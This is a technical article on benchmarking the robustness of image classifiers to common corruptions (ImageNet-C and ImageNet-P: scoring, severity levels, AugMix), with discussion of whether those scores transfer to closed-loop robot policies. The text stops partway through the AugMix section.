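# Benchmarking robustness to common image corruptions, and whether the scores carry over to robots

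## What corruption robustness means for a classifier and for a robot

Corruption robustness is the degree to which a computer-vision system keeps working when something ordinary degrades its input, such as sensor noise, blur, fog, heavy image compression or dirt on the lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the best-known way to measure it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used a computer to degrade the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in a fixed set of ways, then measured how often image classifiers mislabelled them. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has since served as a model for tests in object detection, speech recognition, driving and robotics. Robotics fits this approach less easily, because a classifier only labels a photograph, whereas a robot's output moves the robot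 and usually changes what its camera records next. The central question is how much one can infer about a robot from a score on single degraded photographs.

### A classifier and its test score

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and outputs one label from a fixed list. The ImageNet list most researchers use has 1,000 labels, and the training set that goes with it holds about 1.2 million photographs. In training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal parameters until its outputs mostly match the given labels. Developers then run the trained classifier on a test set, photographs that it did not meet in training, and count the mistakes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the error rate as

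$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y]$$

where $S$ is the test set, $|S|$ the number of photographs in it, $y$ the correct label of photograph $x$, and $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the classifier's label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Accuracy is one minus this number. AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets 43.5% of ImageNet's test photographs wrong, and the later ResNet-50 gets 23.9% wrong. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on a much larger image model from Meta, gives an accuracy of 88.4%, or an error of 11.6%.

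The error on $S$ matters as an estimate of the error on untested photographs. If the test photographs are drawn at random from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the measured error will be close to the error over all of $\mathcal{D}$. Recht and colleagues calculated that with 10,000 photographs, chance shifts the measured error by about one percentage point at most. The estimate applies only to other photographs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. ImageNet's photographs are mostly of good quality, so a low error on them does not imply a low error on blurred or noisy ones.

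Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, took a photograph that the network VGG-16 correctly labelled "Persian cat". After a little blur the network labelled it "toy poodle", and after a little random noise, "chow-chow". The label stayed correct under JPEG compression and low contrast. They also ran four networks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and found that accuracy likewise fell quickly under blur and noise but held up well under compression and loss of contrast. At the second-heaviest noise level they tried, the networks' average accuracy was below 20%, on images that Dodge and Karam judged still easy for a person to recognise.

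The clean score also doesn't reliably show which of two good classifiers will hold up better. *DINOv3* reports that Google's SigLIP 2 does slightly better than DINOv3 on clean photographs, with 89.1% against 88.4%. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, SigLIP 2 scores 30.0 and DINOv3 scores 19.6.

### Average case, worst case and natural shift

A corruption is a change to the input that no adversary has chosen and that leaves the correct answer as it was. A cat in fog is still a cat. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a classifier's corruption robustness as

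$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

In the formula, $(x,y)$ is a clean photograph and its correct label, drawn from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as the training data. The function $c$ is one corruption, such as fog of a given density, and $c(x)$ is the corrupted photograph. The classifier $f$ labels it correctly when $f(c(x))=y$, so the probability $\mathbb{P}$ is the accuracy under that corruption. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}$ averages this accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions, weighting each by how often it occurs in the world.

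A classifier's corruption robustness depends on how much weight each corruption gets. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time in fog and 30% of the time under noise. If fog and noise are equally common, its corruption robustness is 60%; if fog is nine times as common, it is 84%. ImageNet-C's headline figure, the mean Corruption Error (mCE), gives equal weight to 15 types of corruption, which amounts to assuming that frost on the lens is as common as motion blur. Equal weighting is a reasonable convention for comparing classifiers, but it is a guess about the mix of corruptions in any particular camera's images.

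Much of the research on robustness concerns something quite different, namely attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the usual formulation of adversarial robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern of small numbers that an attacker adds to the pixel values. Its size is $\|\delta\|_p$, where $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p=\infty$, for instance, the size is the largest change to any one value. The size can be at most $b$, and the minimum is the accuracy under the permitted pattern that lowers it most. The formula as written applies the same pattern to every photograph. Attacks in common use are harsher because they compute a separate pattern for each photograph from the classifier's gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the error.

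Adversarial robustness is measured by a minimum rather than an average over $C$. The minimum is taken over tiny changes tailored to the classifier, whereas corruptions may be large and are the same for every classifier. Oil on a lens, for example, may do a lot of damage, but nobody has optimised the smear to fool a particular classifier.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two properties are independent. They tested a ResNet-18 network on five broad classes of animal. To score robustness, they divided accuracy on corrupted or attacked images by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss. Training on ten kinds of corruption (including rotations and flips) raised the average score on those ten from 0.85 to 0.97, but left the score against a simple attack with full access to the network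 at 0.02. Training on that attack raised the attack score to 0.62 and left the corruption average at 0.85.

Their own results support a weaker conclusion. The attack-trained network improved from 0.81 to 0.91 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.91 on blur, but got worse on contrast, brightness and several other changes, so the gains and losses cancelled out in the average. A test set with more noise and blur could have led to a different conclusion. ImageNet-C is such a set because seven of its 15 corruption types are noises or blurs, an imbalance that Laugros and colleagues criticise.

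Hendrycks and Dietterich use "perturbation" to mean a very small change between successive versions of one image, milder than a corruption. Perturbation robustness is the probability that the classifier's label stays the same across such a change. It doesn't depend on whether the label is correct, so a classifier that labels a cat as a dog in every version gets a perfect score.

Corruptions and attacks are both kinds of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if someone made it by modifying existing images, and natural if the test images are unmodified. ImageNet-C is synthetic. An example of a natural shift is the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built by repeating the original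 collection procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site and uploads from a similar period. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original.

With synthetic shifts, an experimenter can set the strength and change one thing at a time. Natural shifts are real, but it is often hard to tell which difference harmed performance. Oil that an experimenter puts on a lens falls somewhere in between, because it is deliberate, like a synthetic corruption, but acts on the light before any image exists.

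### A robot arm with a smeared lens

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *StableVLA*. Their two-armed robot, with one camera on its head and one on each wrist, had to pick up a doll, put it in a box and close the lid. They smeared oil on the camera lens in some trials and put a plastic cover over it in others.

The software that controls such a robot is a policy, a function that turns observations into actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) defines as pretrained vision-language models fine-tuned to output robot actions. In the standard design, an encoder condenses the camera image, a projector converts the result into input for the language model, and the language model combines it with a written instruction to produce the next action.

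An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to success or failure, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. Researchers have to define what counts as success. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested simulated agents that navigate through apartments. It counted an episode as a success only if the agent gave its stop command within 0.2 metres of the goal, and it allowed 300 steps. An agent that stopped 0.3 metres from the goal therefore counted as a failure, just like one that never left its starting point.

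There are two ways to measure what the smear does. In open-loop evaluation, an engineer takes recordings of a person steering the arm through the doll task, adds an artificial smear to each frame, feeds the frames to the policy and compares its actions with the recorded ones. The robot doesn't move, and the policy's output has no effect on which frame comes next. This takes little effort and is exactly repeatable, but as *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out, it assumes that the robot never leaves the situations in the recording. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the error on recorded actions may predict success poorly when several actions would work. For example, a policy that grasps the doll from the left scores worse if the human operator grasped it from the right, even if its grasp is good. Some failures may also be missing from the recording. *From Teleoperation to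 Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports that no offline measure tracked how often a robot picked up its object, plausibly because grasps fail at first contact and replayed images do not reproduce that moment.

In closed-loop evaluation the arm moves. Suppose the smear hides one edge of the doll and the policy sends the gripper two centimetres too far to the left. The wrist camera has now moved as well. Its next image may show the doll through a clean part of the lens, in which case the policy can correct itself, or the doll may have slipped out of view. In symbols, with $s_t$ for the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, $g$ for the camera, $\pi$ for the policy and $T$ for the physics:

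$$o_t = c(g(s_t)),\qquad a_t=\pi(o_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=T(s_t,a_t)$$

The observation $o_t$ is the corrupted image, the policy uses it to choose the action $a_t$, and the action affects the next state. In the definition for classifiers, the clean photographs come from a fixed distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the corruption affects $c(x)$ but not $x$. In the closed loop, the corruption also affects $x$, because it changes the robot's action and therefore the scene in front of the camera. Two policies tested with the same dirty lens therefore see different scenes. Whether their early errors accumulate or fade depends on the task and the policy.

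ImageNet-C averages scores over many corruptions, but a robot with oil on its lens has the same smear in every frame of the episode, and performing well in fog doesn't help it. Robots can also suffer dynamics corruptions, such as a failed motor or a steady drift to one side, which have no counterpart in a test on still images.

Closed-loop tests can use synthetic corruptions instead of real dirt. Fu and colleagues also used software to add ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise and defocus blur to the live camera images while the robot worked. Whether a corruption is synthetic and whether the loop is closed are separate choices, so if a study changes both at once, researchers cannot tell which change made the difference.

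### Three questions in "do the scores transfer?"

People who ask whether corruption scores transfer from still images to robots may have any of three things in mind.

Someone who asks whether scores carry over to robots may want to know whether the same corruptions are hardest for both classifiers and robots. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 classifier, the type of network that also processed images for their navigation agents. Motion blur cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 10.1%, while spatter, which simulates dirt or droplets on the lens, cut it to 19.7%. The order was reversed for an agent heading towards given coordinates, which succeeded in 98.8% of episodes with clean images, 95.7% under motion blur and only 33.6% under spatter. That agent had a position sensor and a compass, which presumably helped it navigate despite the blur. When the task was to find an object without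 those aids, success fell from 31.1% to 10.6% under motion blur and 6.8% under spatter, a much narrower gap. The hardest corruptions can therefore differ between robot tasks as well as between a classifier and a robot.

Software corruptions and real ones may also rank models differently. On the doll task, Fu and colleagues compared their own VLA, StableVLA, with $\pi_{0.5}$, an older and larger model that many groups still use as a base for fine-tuning. With clean lenses, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed eight episodes out of ten and StableVLA completed six. Under software noise, across three severity levels, StableVLA completed 43% of episodes and $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 17%. With real oil on the lens, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed five out of ten and StableVLA four. With the plastic cover, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed four and StableVLA five. A difference of one episode in ten is too small to rank the models, but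 StableVLA's clear lead under software noise did not reappear under oil, even though the robot, task and models were the same.

Classifiers can keep their ranking on a new test set and still lose accuracy. Recht and colleagues found the order of classifiers almost unchanged on their new test set, but the accuracy of the best one dropped 11 points, from 83% to 72%.

A model can be more robust than another and still be less accurate under a shift. Taori and colleagues imagine one classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust because it loses less, although the second is still right more often. Similarly, in the oil trials, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in three fewer episodes and StableVLA in two fewer, but $\pi_{0.5}$ still put more dolls in boxes.

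Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others. If every policy lost a third as many points as the classifier built on the same encoder, the same corruptions would be hardest in both settings, but the classifier's scores would overstate the policy's loss by a factor of three. Two encoders could also keep their average order while the corruption that hurts them most changed from blur to spatter. An engineer deciding whether to fit a lens wiper needs to know which corruptions do the damage, and one choosing between two encoders needs their ranking. Anyone deciding whether the arm can work next to people when its lens is dirty needs to know the size of the loss.

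## How ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are built and scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled photographs on which researchers usually test their classifiers. They applied 15 types of corruption to every photograph, each at five levels of severity. This produced 75 corrupted versions of the set, or 3.75 million images, which keep their original labels. They also made ImageNet-P from the same photographs, to test whether a classifier's answer stays the same while an image changes very slightly.

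### Fifteen corruptions in four families

Three of the corruptions are kinds of noise. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete packets, and impulse noise sets scattered pixel values to their maximum or minimum, as bit errors can. The four blurs are defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. The four weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and brightness. The four digital corruptions are contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

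Motion blur and zoom blur are the two corruptions that a robot would cause itself, by turning or driving forward quickly. In ImageNet-C, neither comes from actual movement, and the direction of the motion blur is random. Other corruptions also vary at random within a severity level, so the fog differs from one photograph to the next.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Some researchers instead compute the corruptions in memory, without the compression. Taori and colleagues tested the two versions separately because the extra compression can noticeably change a classifier's accuracy. The benchmark's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness* reproduces, strongly recommend using the published files so that everyone scores the same images. A closed-loop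 robot test can't use pre-made files because its camera images don't exist until the robot moves.

### Gaussian noise and fog, pixel by pixel

A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 to 255. To add Gaussian noise, the code divides the numbers by 255, adds a separate random amount to each one, cuts off whatever falls below 0 or above 1, and scales the result back up. For one value $x_i$ between 0 and 1:

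$$x_i' = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ x_i+\sigma z_i)\big),\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

Here $z_i$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the change and depends on the severity level.

Fog takes two steps. The code first generates a random map $h$ of fog density, with values from 0 to 1, and then mixes it with the photograph:

$$x_i' = \frac{m\,(x_i + t\,h_i)}{m+t}$$

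In this formula, $m$ is the brightest value in the photograph and $t$ is the thickness of the fog. The map comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw clouds and landscapes. It starts with a coarse grid, sets the middle of each square to the average of its corners plus a random offset, does the same for the diamonds this creates, then halves the spacing and repeats. A decay parameter $w$ determines how fast the random offsets shrink as the grid gets finer. When $w$ is small, the fine offsets stay large and the fog is patchier.

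| Severity level | Noise: $\sigma$ | Fog: thickness $t$ | Fog: decay $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

These values are in the source code of YAMLE, a machine-learning package whose corruption functions are adapted from the benchmark's. *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022), which reused the original code, lists the same values for noise.

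A mid-grey pixel has the value 128, or about 0.50 after division by 255. At level 5, a random draw one standard deviation above zero raises it to 0.88, or 225 on the original scale. About 19% of such values become completely black or white at that level, and almost none do at level 1.

These changes are large compared with adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) points out that noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves an image with $n$ values about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ from the original. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, that distance is about 31 at level 1. With noise of that strength, one classifier mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in about one of every 1,000 noisy versions, while a deliberate attack found an error at a distance of only 0.19.

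Fog mainly reduces contrast. If the photograph contains a pure white point, so that $m=1$, level 1 fog shrinks every difference in brightness to 40% of its original size, while the fog's light and dark patches can span up to 60% of the brightness range. At level 5 the figures are 25% and 75%. The fog map doesn't depend on distance, so the fog can be thicker over a dog in the foreground than over the hills behind it.

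### What a severity level means

Each corruption has its own parameter values for each severity level, and the levels have no common unit across corruptions. For defocus blur, level 3 is a blurring disc with a radius of 6 pixels. For fog, it is a thickness of 2.5 and a decay of 1.7.

Defocus blur and fog are about equally hard for AlexNet, which misclassifies 82.0% of images under defocus blur and 81.9% in fog, averaged over the five severity levels. But the published scores of ResNet-50 imply error rates of about 61% under defocus blur and 54% in fog. No choice of levels could make the two corruptions equally hard for every classifier. Some later benchmarks for robot policies grade difficulty by how often models fail, so the grades depend on which models the researchers used.

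The levels of a single corruption are not always steps along one scale either. Spatter, one of the extra corruptions described below, imitates drops of pale turquoise water at levels 1 to 3 and brown mud at levels 4 and 5. Elastic distortion shifts the whole image much more at level 2 than at level 5, where most of the damage comes from small local ripples. In YAMLE's code, the values also depend on image size. For 32-by-32-pixel images, the strongest Gaussian noise has $\sigma=0.10$, which is weaker than level 2 for ImageNet. Blur radii are in pixels, so a 6-pixel blur harms an object that fills a high-resolution camera frame less than the same object in a small photograph. "Severity 3" in a robotics paper can therefore mean something quite different from severity 3 in ImageNet-C, even with identical code.

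In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) checked how much of the possible range of damage ImageNet-C's five severity levels cover. They used a standard measure of image quality to place each corrupted image on a scale from 0 (no visible information lost) to 1 (all of it lost). They divided the scale into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. Across the nine corruptions they compared, coverage ranged from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness.

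Nearly all of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images are in the more damaged half of the scale. Mild grain, which is probably what a camera in a well-lit workshop produces most of the time, is almost absent. This gap can change how models rank. SIN, a ResNet-50 trained on images repainted in various artistic styles, was more accurate than a variant called SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but less accurate when Shen and colleagues gave every degree of damage equal weight.

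Some images at the highest severity level may be too damaged to be a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for altering a model's internal representation of an image, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. If nobody can see the object, it is hard to argue that the correct answer is still the same. ImageNet-C's own score gives level 5 the same weight as level 1. *SwordBench* also found that two very similar corruptions can affect a model differently at the same level. The accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, began to fall visibly at level 3 under Gaussian noise but only at level 4 under shot noise.

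### The rule against training on the test

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that people handle unfamiliar changes to an image well, such as a new Instagram filter. Networks often fail on them, and earlier researchers had found that training a network on one kind of blur does not teach it to handle other kinds. A network trained on the 15 test corruptions may therefore score well and still fail on others.

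The protocol allows training on ImageNet and any other data, with standard augmentations such as cropping and mirroring. Researchers may also train on other distortions, such as uniform noise. The protocol discourages training on the test corruptions, and anyone who does so should declare it. The boundary is not very sharp, because uniform noise looks much like Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions.

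ImageNet-C also has four extra corruptions, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter, and saturation makes colours more or less vivid. Researchers can use these four for decisions during development, such as how strong to make a new training method, and keep the other 15 for the final test.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) were stricter about training. They wrote that a network should not train on any of the 75 corruptions, though it could train on the extra ones. They also warned that results on corrupted 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger images. The second dataset in that version was Icons-50, which tested whether classifiers recognise icons drawn in an unfamiliar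 style. The 2019 paper supersedes that version and replaces Icons-50 with ImageNet-P.

### From error rates to the mean Corruption Error

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at level $s$. The Corruption Error (CE) adds up the errors at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

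The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to put easy and hard corruptions on a similar footing. Without it, a corruption with very high error rates, such as impulse noise, would add more to the average than a mild one, such as brightness.

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being good on clean images. The relative CE therefore subtracts the error on clean images, $E_{\text{clean}}$, and compares only the increases:

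$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of the 15 relative CE values.

ResNet-50 has a CE of 80% on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's mean error over the five levels of that noise is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's mean error is $0.80\times 88.6\%$, or about 70.9%. ResNet-50's clean error is 23.9%, so the noise raises its error by 47.0 percentage points. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so its error rises by 45.1 points. ResNet-50's relative CE is the ratio of these increases, $47.0/45.1$, or about 104%, which agrees with the published figure.

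On these numbers, ResNet-50's error is 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and nearly 18 points lower in noise, so noise raises its error by 1.9 points more. In general, a new classifier has a lower CE than an old one whenever its gain on clean images is larger than its extra loss under corruption. The CE is the relevant figure for choosing a classifier for a noisy camera. The relative CE is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design handles noise itself any better.

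The published values for all 15 corruptions are as follows.

| Corruption | AlexNet mean error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
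| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic distortion | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |
| **Average** | **78.9** | **76.7** | **105.0** |

The relative score favors poor classifiers because they have less accuracy to lose. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, and impulse noise raises it by 48.8. ResNet-50's error can rise by up to 76.1 points. Even a program that guesses labels at random gets a perfect relative mCE of 0, because it is equally bad on clean and corrupted images.

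### How the baseline and the mix of corruptions weight the score

Any baseline gives a usable score, but the choice of baseline changes how much weight each corruption gets in the mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet and write that any other baseline would do, even an imaginary classifier that is always wrong. With AlexNet, removing ten percentage points of error under brightness lowers the brightness CE by $10/56.5$, or about 18 points on the scale of 100, and the mCE by 1.2. Removing ten points under impulse noise lowers the impulse noise CE by 11 and the mCE by only 0.7.

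The weights are more uneven in the relative mCE. AlexNet's error rises by only 13.0 points under brightness, against 48.8 under impulse noise, so one point of error counts almost four times as much under brightness. JPEG compression also gets a large weight, because it raises AlexNet's error by only 17.2 points. SqueezeNet, a small network designed to use little memory, has a relative CE of 229 on JPEG compression and a relative mCE of 117.9. JPEG compression alone accounts for nearly half of the amount by which SqueezeNet's relative mCE exceeds AlexNet's 100.

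The choice of corruptions also affects the score. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) trained networks on one corruption at a time and tested each network on the others. If training on defocus blur improves robustness to glass blur nearly as much as training on glass blur does, the two overlap heavily, and the benchmark in effect counts one skill twice. They found that the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly.

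They then compared results on the eight corruptions that overlap most (all the noises and blurs, plus pixelation) with results on the other seven. The good mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with ANT, a method that adds noise to the training images, came largely from noise and blur. Its average CE was 21 points lower than a standard ResNet-50's on the group of eight, but only 5 points lower on the group of seven.

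Some kinds of image damage are unlike any corruption in ImageNet-C. Laugros and colleagues covered a random square of each image with a single shade, roughly as a blob of dirt on a lens might. Training a model on any of the 15 corruptions did not help it handle the covered square or a plain border around the image. Of four ResNet-50 models with better ImageNet-C scores than the standard one, three did worse with the covered square and the fourth did no better. An engineer who chooses a model by its mCE could therefore end up with one that handles dirt on a robot's camera less well.

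Published robustness scores, even those called "mCE", are not all comparable, because papers normalize them differently. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, define mCE as the plain average error, without dividing by AlexNet's, and report 49.95% as the best result so far for a ResNet-50. AlexNet's average error is 78.9%, so their figure is roughly 63 on the original scale. The benchmark's own leaderboard, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, already listed a ResNet-50 with a better score, 53.6. *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* uses another measure, the loss as a percentage of the model's own clean score.

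### ImageNet-P: does the answer stay the same?

ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a short sequence of more than 30 frames, with very little change from one frame to the next. In a translation sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The ten perturbations are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. In most sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before it, but in the two noise sequences, each frame is the clean photograph with fresh noise added.

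The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier changes its answer. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and $x^{(i)}_j$ for frame $j$ of sequence $i$:

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left[f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\right]$$

For noise, the model's prediction on each frame is compared with its prediction on the first, clean frame instead of the previous one. The model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's is its flip rate, and the average flip rate over the ten perturbations is the mean Flip Rate (mFR). As with the mCE, AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

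On the scale sequences, where the picture gradually changes size, ResNet-18's predicted label changed at 15.6% of the steps. That is between four and five changes over 30 steps, though a person would see the picture as the same throughout. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability of 23.5% on these sequences gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%.

A second measure, the top-5 distance, measures how much the order of the classifier's five most likely labels changes between frames. The distance is 2 if the two most likely labels swap, and 1 if the fifth and sixth swap, because only one of those two moves is within the top five. The mT5D is this distance averaged over the perturbations, again relative to AlexNet.

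ImageNet-P resembles a robot's camera feed more closely than ImageNet-C does, because each of its sequences shows successive views of one scene. It is still an open-loop test, so a brief change in the predicted label adds one error but doesn't affect the frames that follow.

### The results of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that spanned about five years of progress on ImageNet. All of them had trained only on clean images.

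| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images, and that robustness itself had barely changed. That is true on average, but outside the noise corruptions, robustness to most individual corruptions did change. ResNet-50 was much more robust than AlexNet to brightness (relative CE of 62) and fog (79), but less robust to elastic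 distortion (146) and JPEG compression (132). The relative score magnifies these two setbacks because AlexNet loses so little accuracy under either corruption.

DenseNet and ResNeXt were exceptions to the pattern. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, and a ResNeXt processes the image along many parallel paths. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7). Larger versions did better still, with ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

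Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried changing the images before classification. Histogram equalisation spreads out brightness values so that dull regions gain contrast. They applied it separately to small regions of each image and trained a ResNet-50 for five more passes over the treated images. Its mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, and its clean error fell slightly too. A program that removes noise raised the mCE to 82.1. They suspected that it also removed fine detail from images that had no noise, so the losses on other corruptions outweighed the gains on noise. This is a warning for robotics, where filtering the camera image is an obvious thing to try.

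Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against attacks, trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and for an attacked version of it. Other researchers had already shown how to get around this defence, but training a ResNet-50 with it still lowered the flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

Networks did not always rank in the same order on the two datasets. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mFR (66.9 against 72.8). The two measures on ImageNet-P could also move in opposite directions, even though they use the same frames and network outputs. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, improved VGG-19's flip rate from 66.9 to 65.1 but worsened its top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5.

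## Experiments on still images: what raises the score, and why

A standard ResNet-50 mislabels about 61% of the images in ImageNet-C. The published score for DINOv3, released in 2025, implies an error of roughly 15%. In the years between, researchers measured how the score changed when they altered the training images, the network or the amount of data. Their experiments explain much of the improvement, but also show that part of it depends on which corruptions the benchmark contains.

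### AugMix: training on blended copies

Data augmentation means altering training images at random, so that a network learns to give many versions of a picture the same label. The obvious preparation for fog would be to train on fog, but the benchmark's rules discourage that. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built varied images out of ordinary edits instead. For each training photograph, the program does the following:

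1. It picks one to three edits at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels, and applies them in sequence at random strengths.
2. It goes back to the original photograph and repeats this twice, which gives three altered copies.
3. It blends the three copies pixel by pixel, with random weights that add up to one.
4. It blends the result with the original photograph, again with a random weight.

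In symbols, with $g_i(x)$ for the $i$-th altered copy of photograph $x$, $w_i$ for its weight and $m$ for the weight of the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,g_i(x)$$

If $m$ is 0.4 and the three weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40% of the final image and the copies make up 30%, 18% and 12%. A long chain of edits can make a picture unrecognisable, but blending keeps it close to the original while adding variety.

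AugMix also changes what the network has to learn. The program makes two blended versions of each photograph and penalises the network if its three answers differ. Let $p_0$ be the probabilities that the network assigns to the labels for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the two blended versions, and $M$ the average of all three. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big)$$

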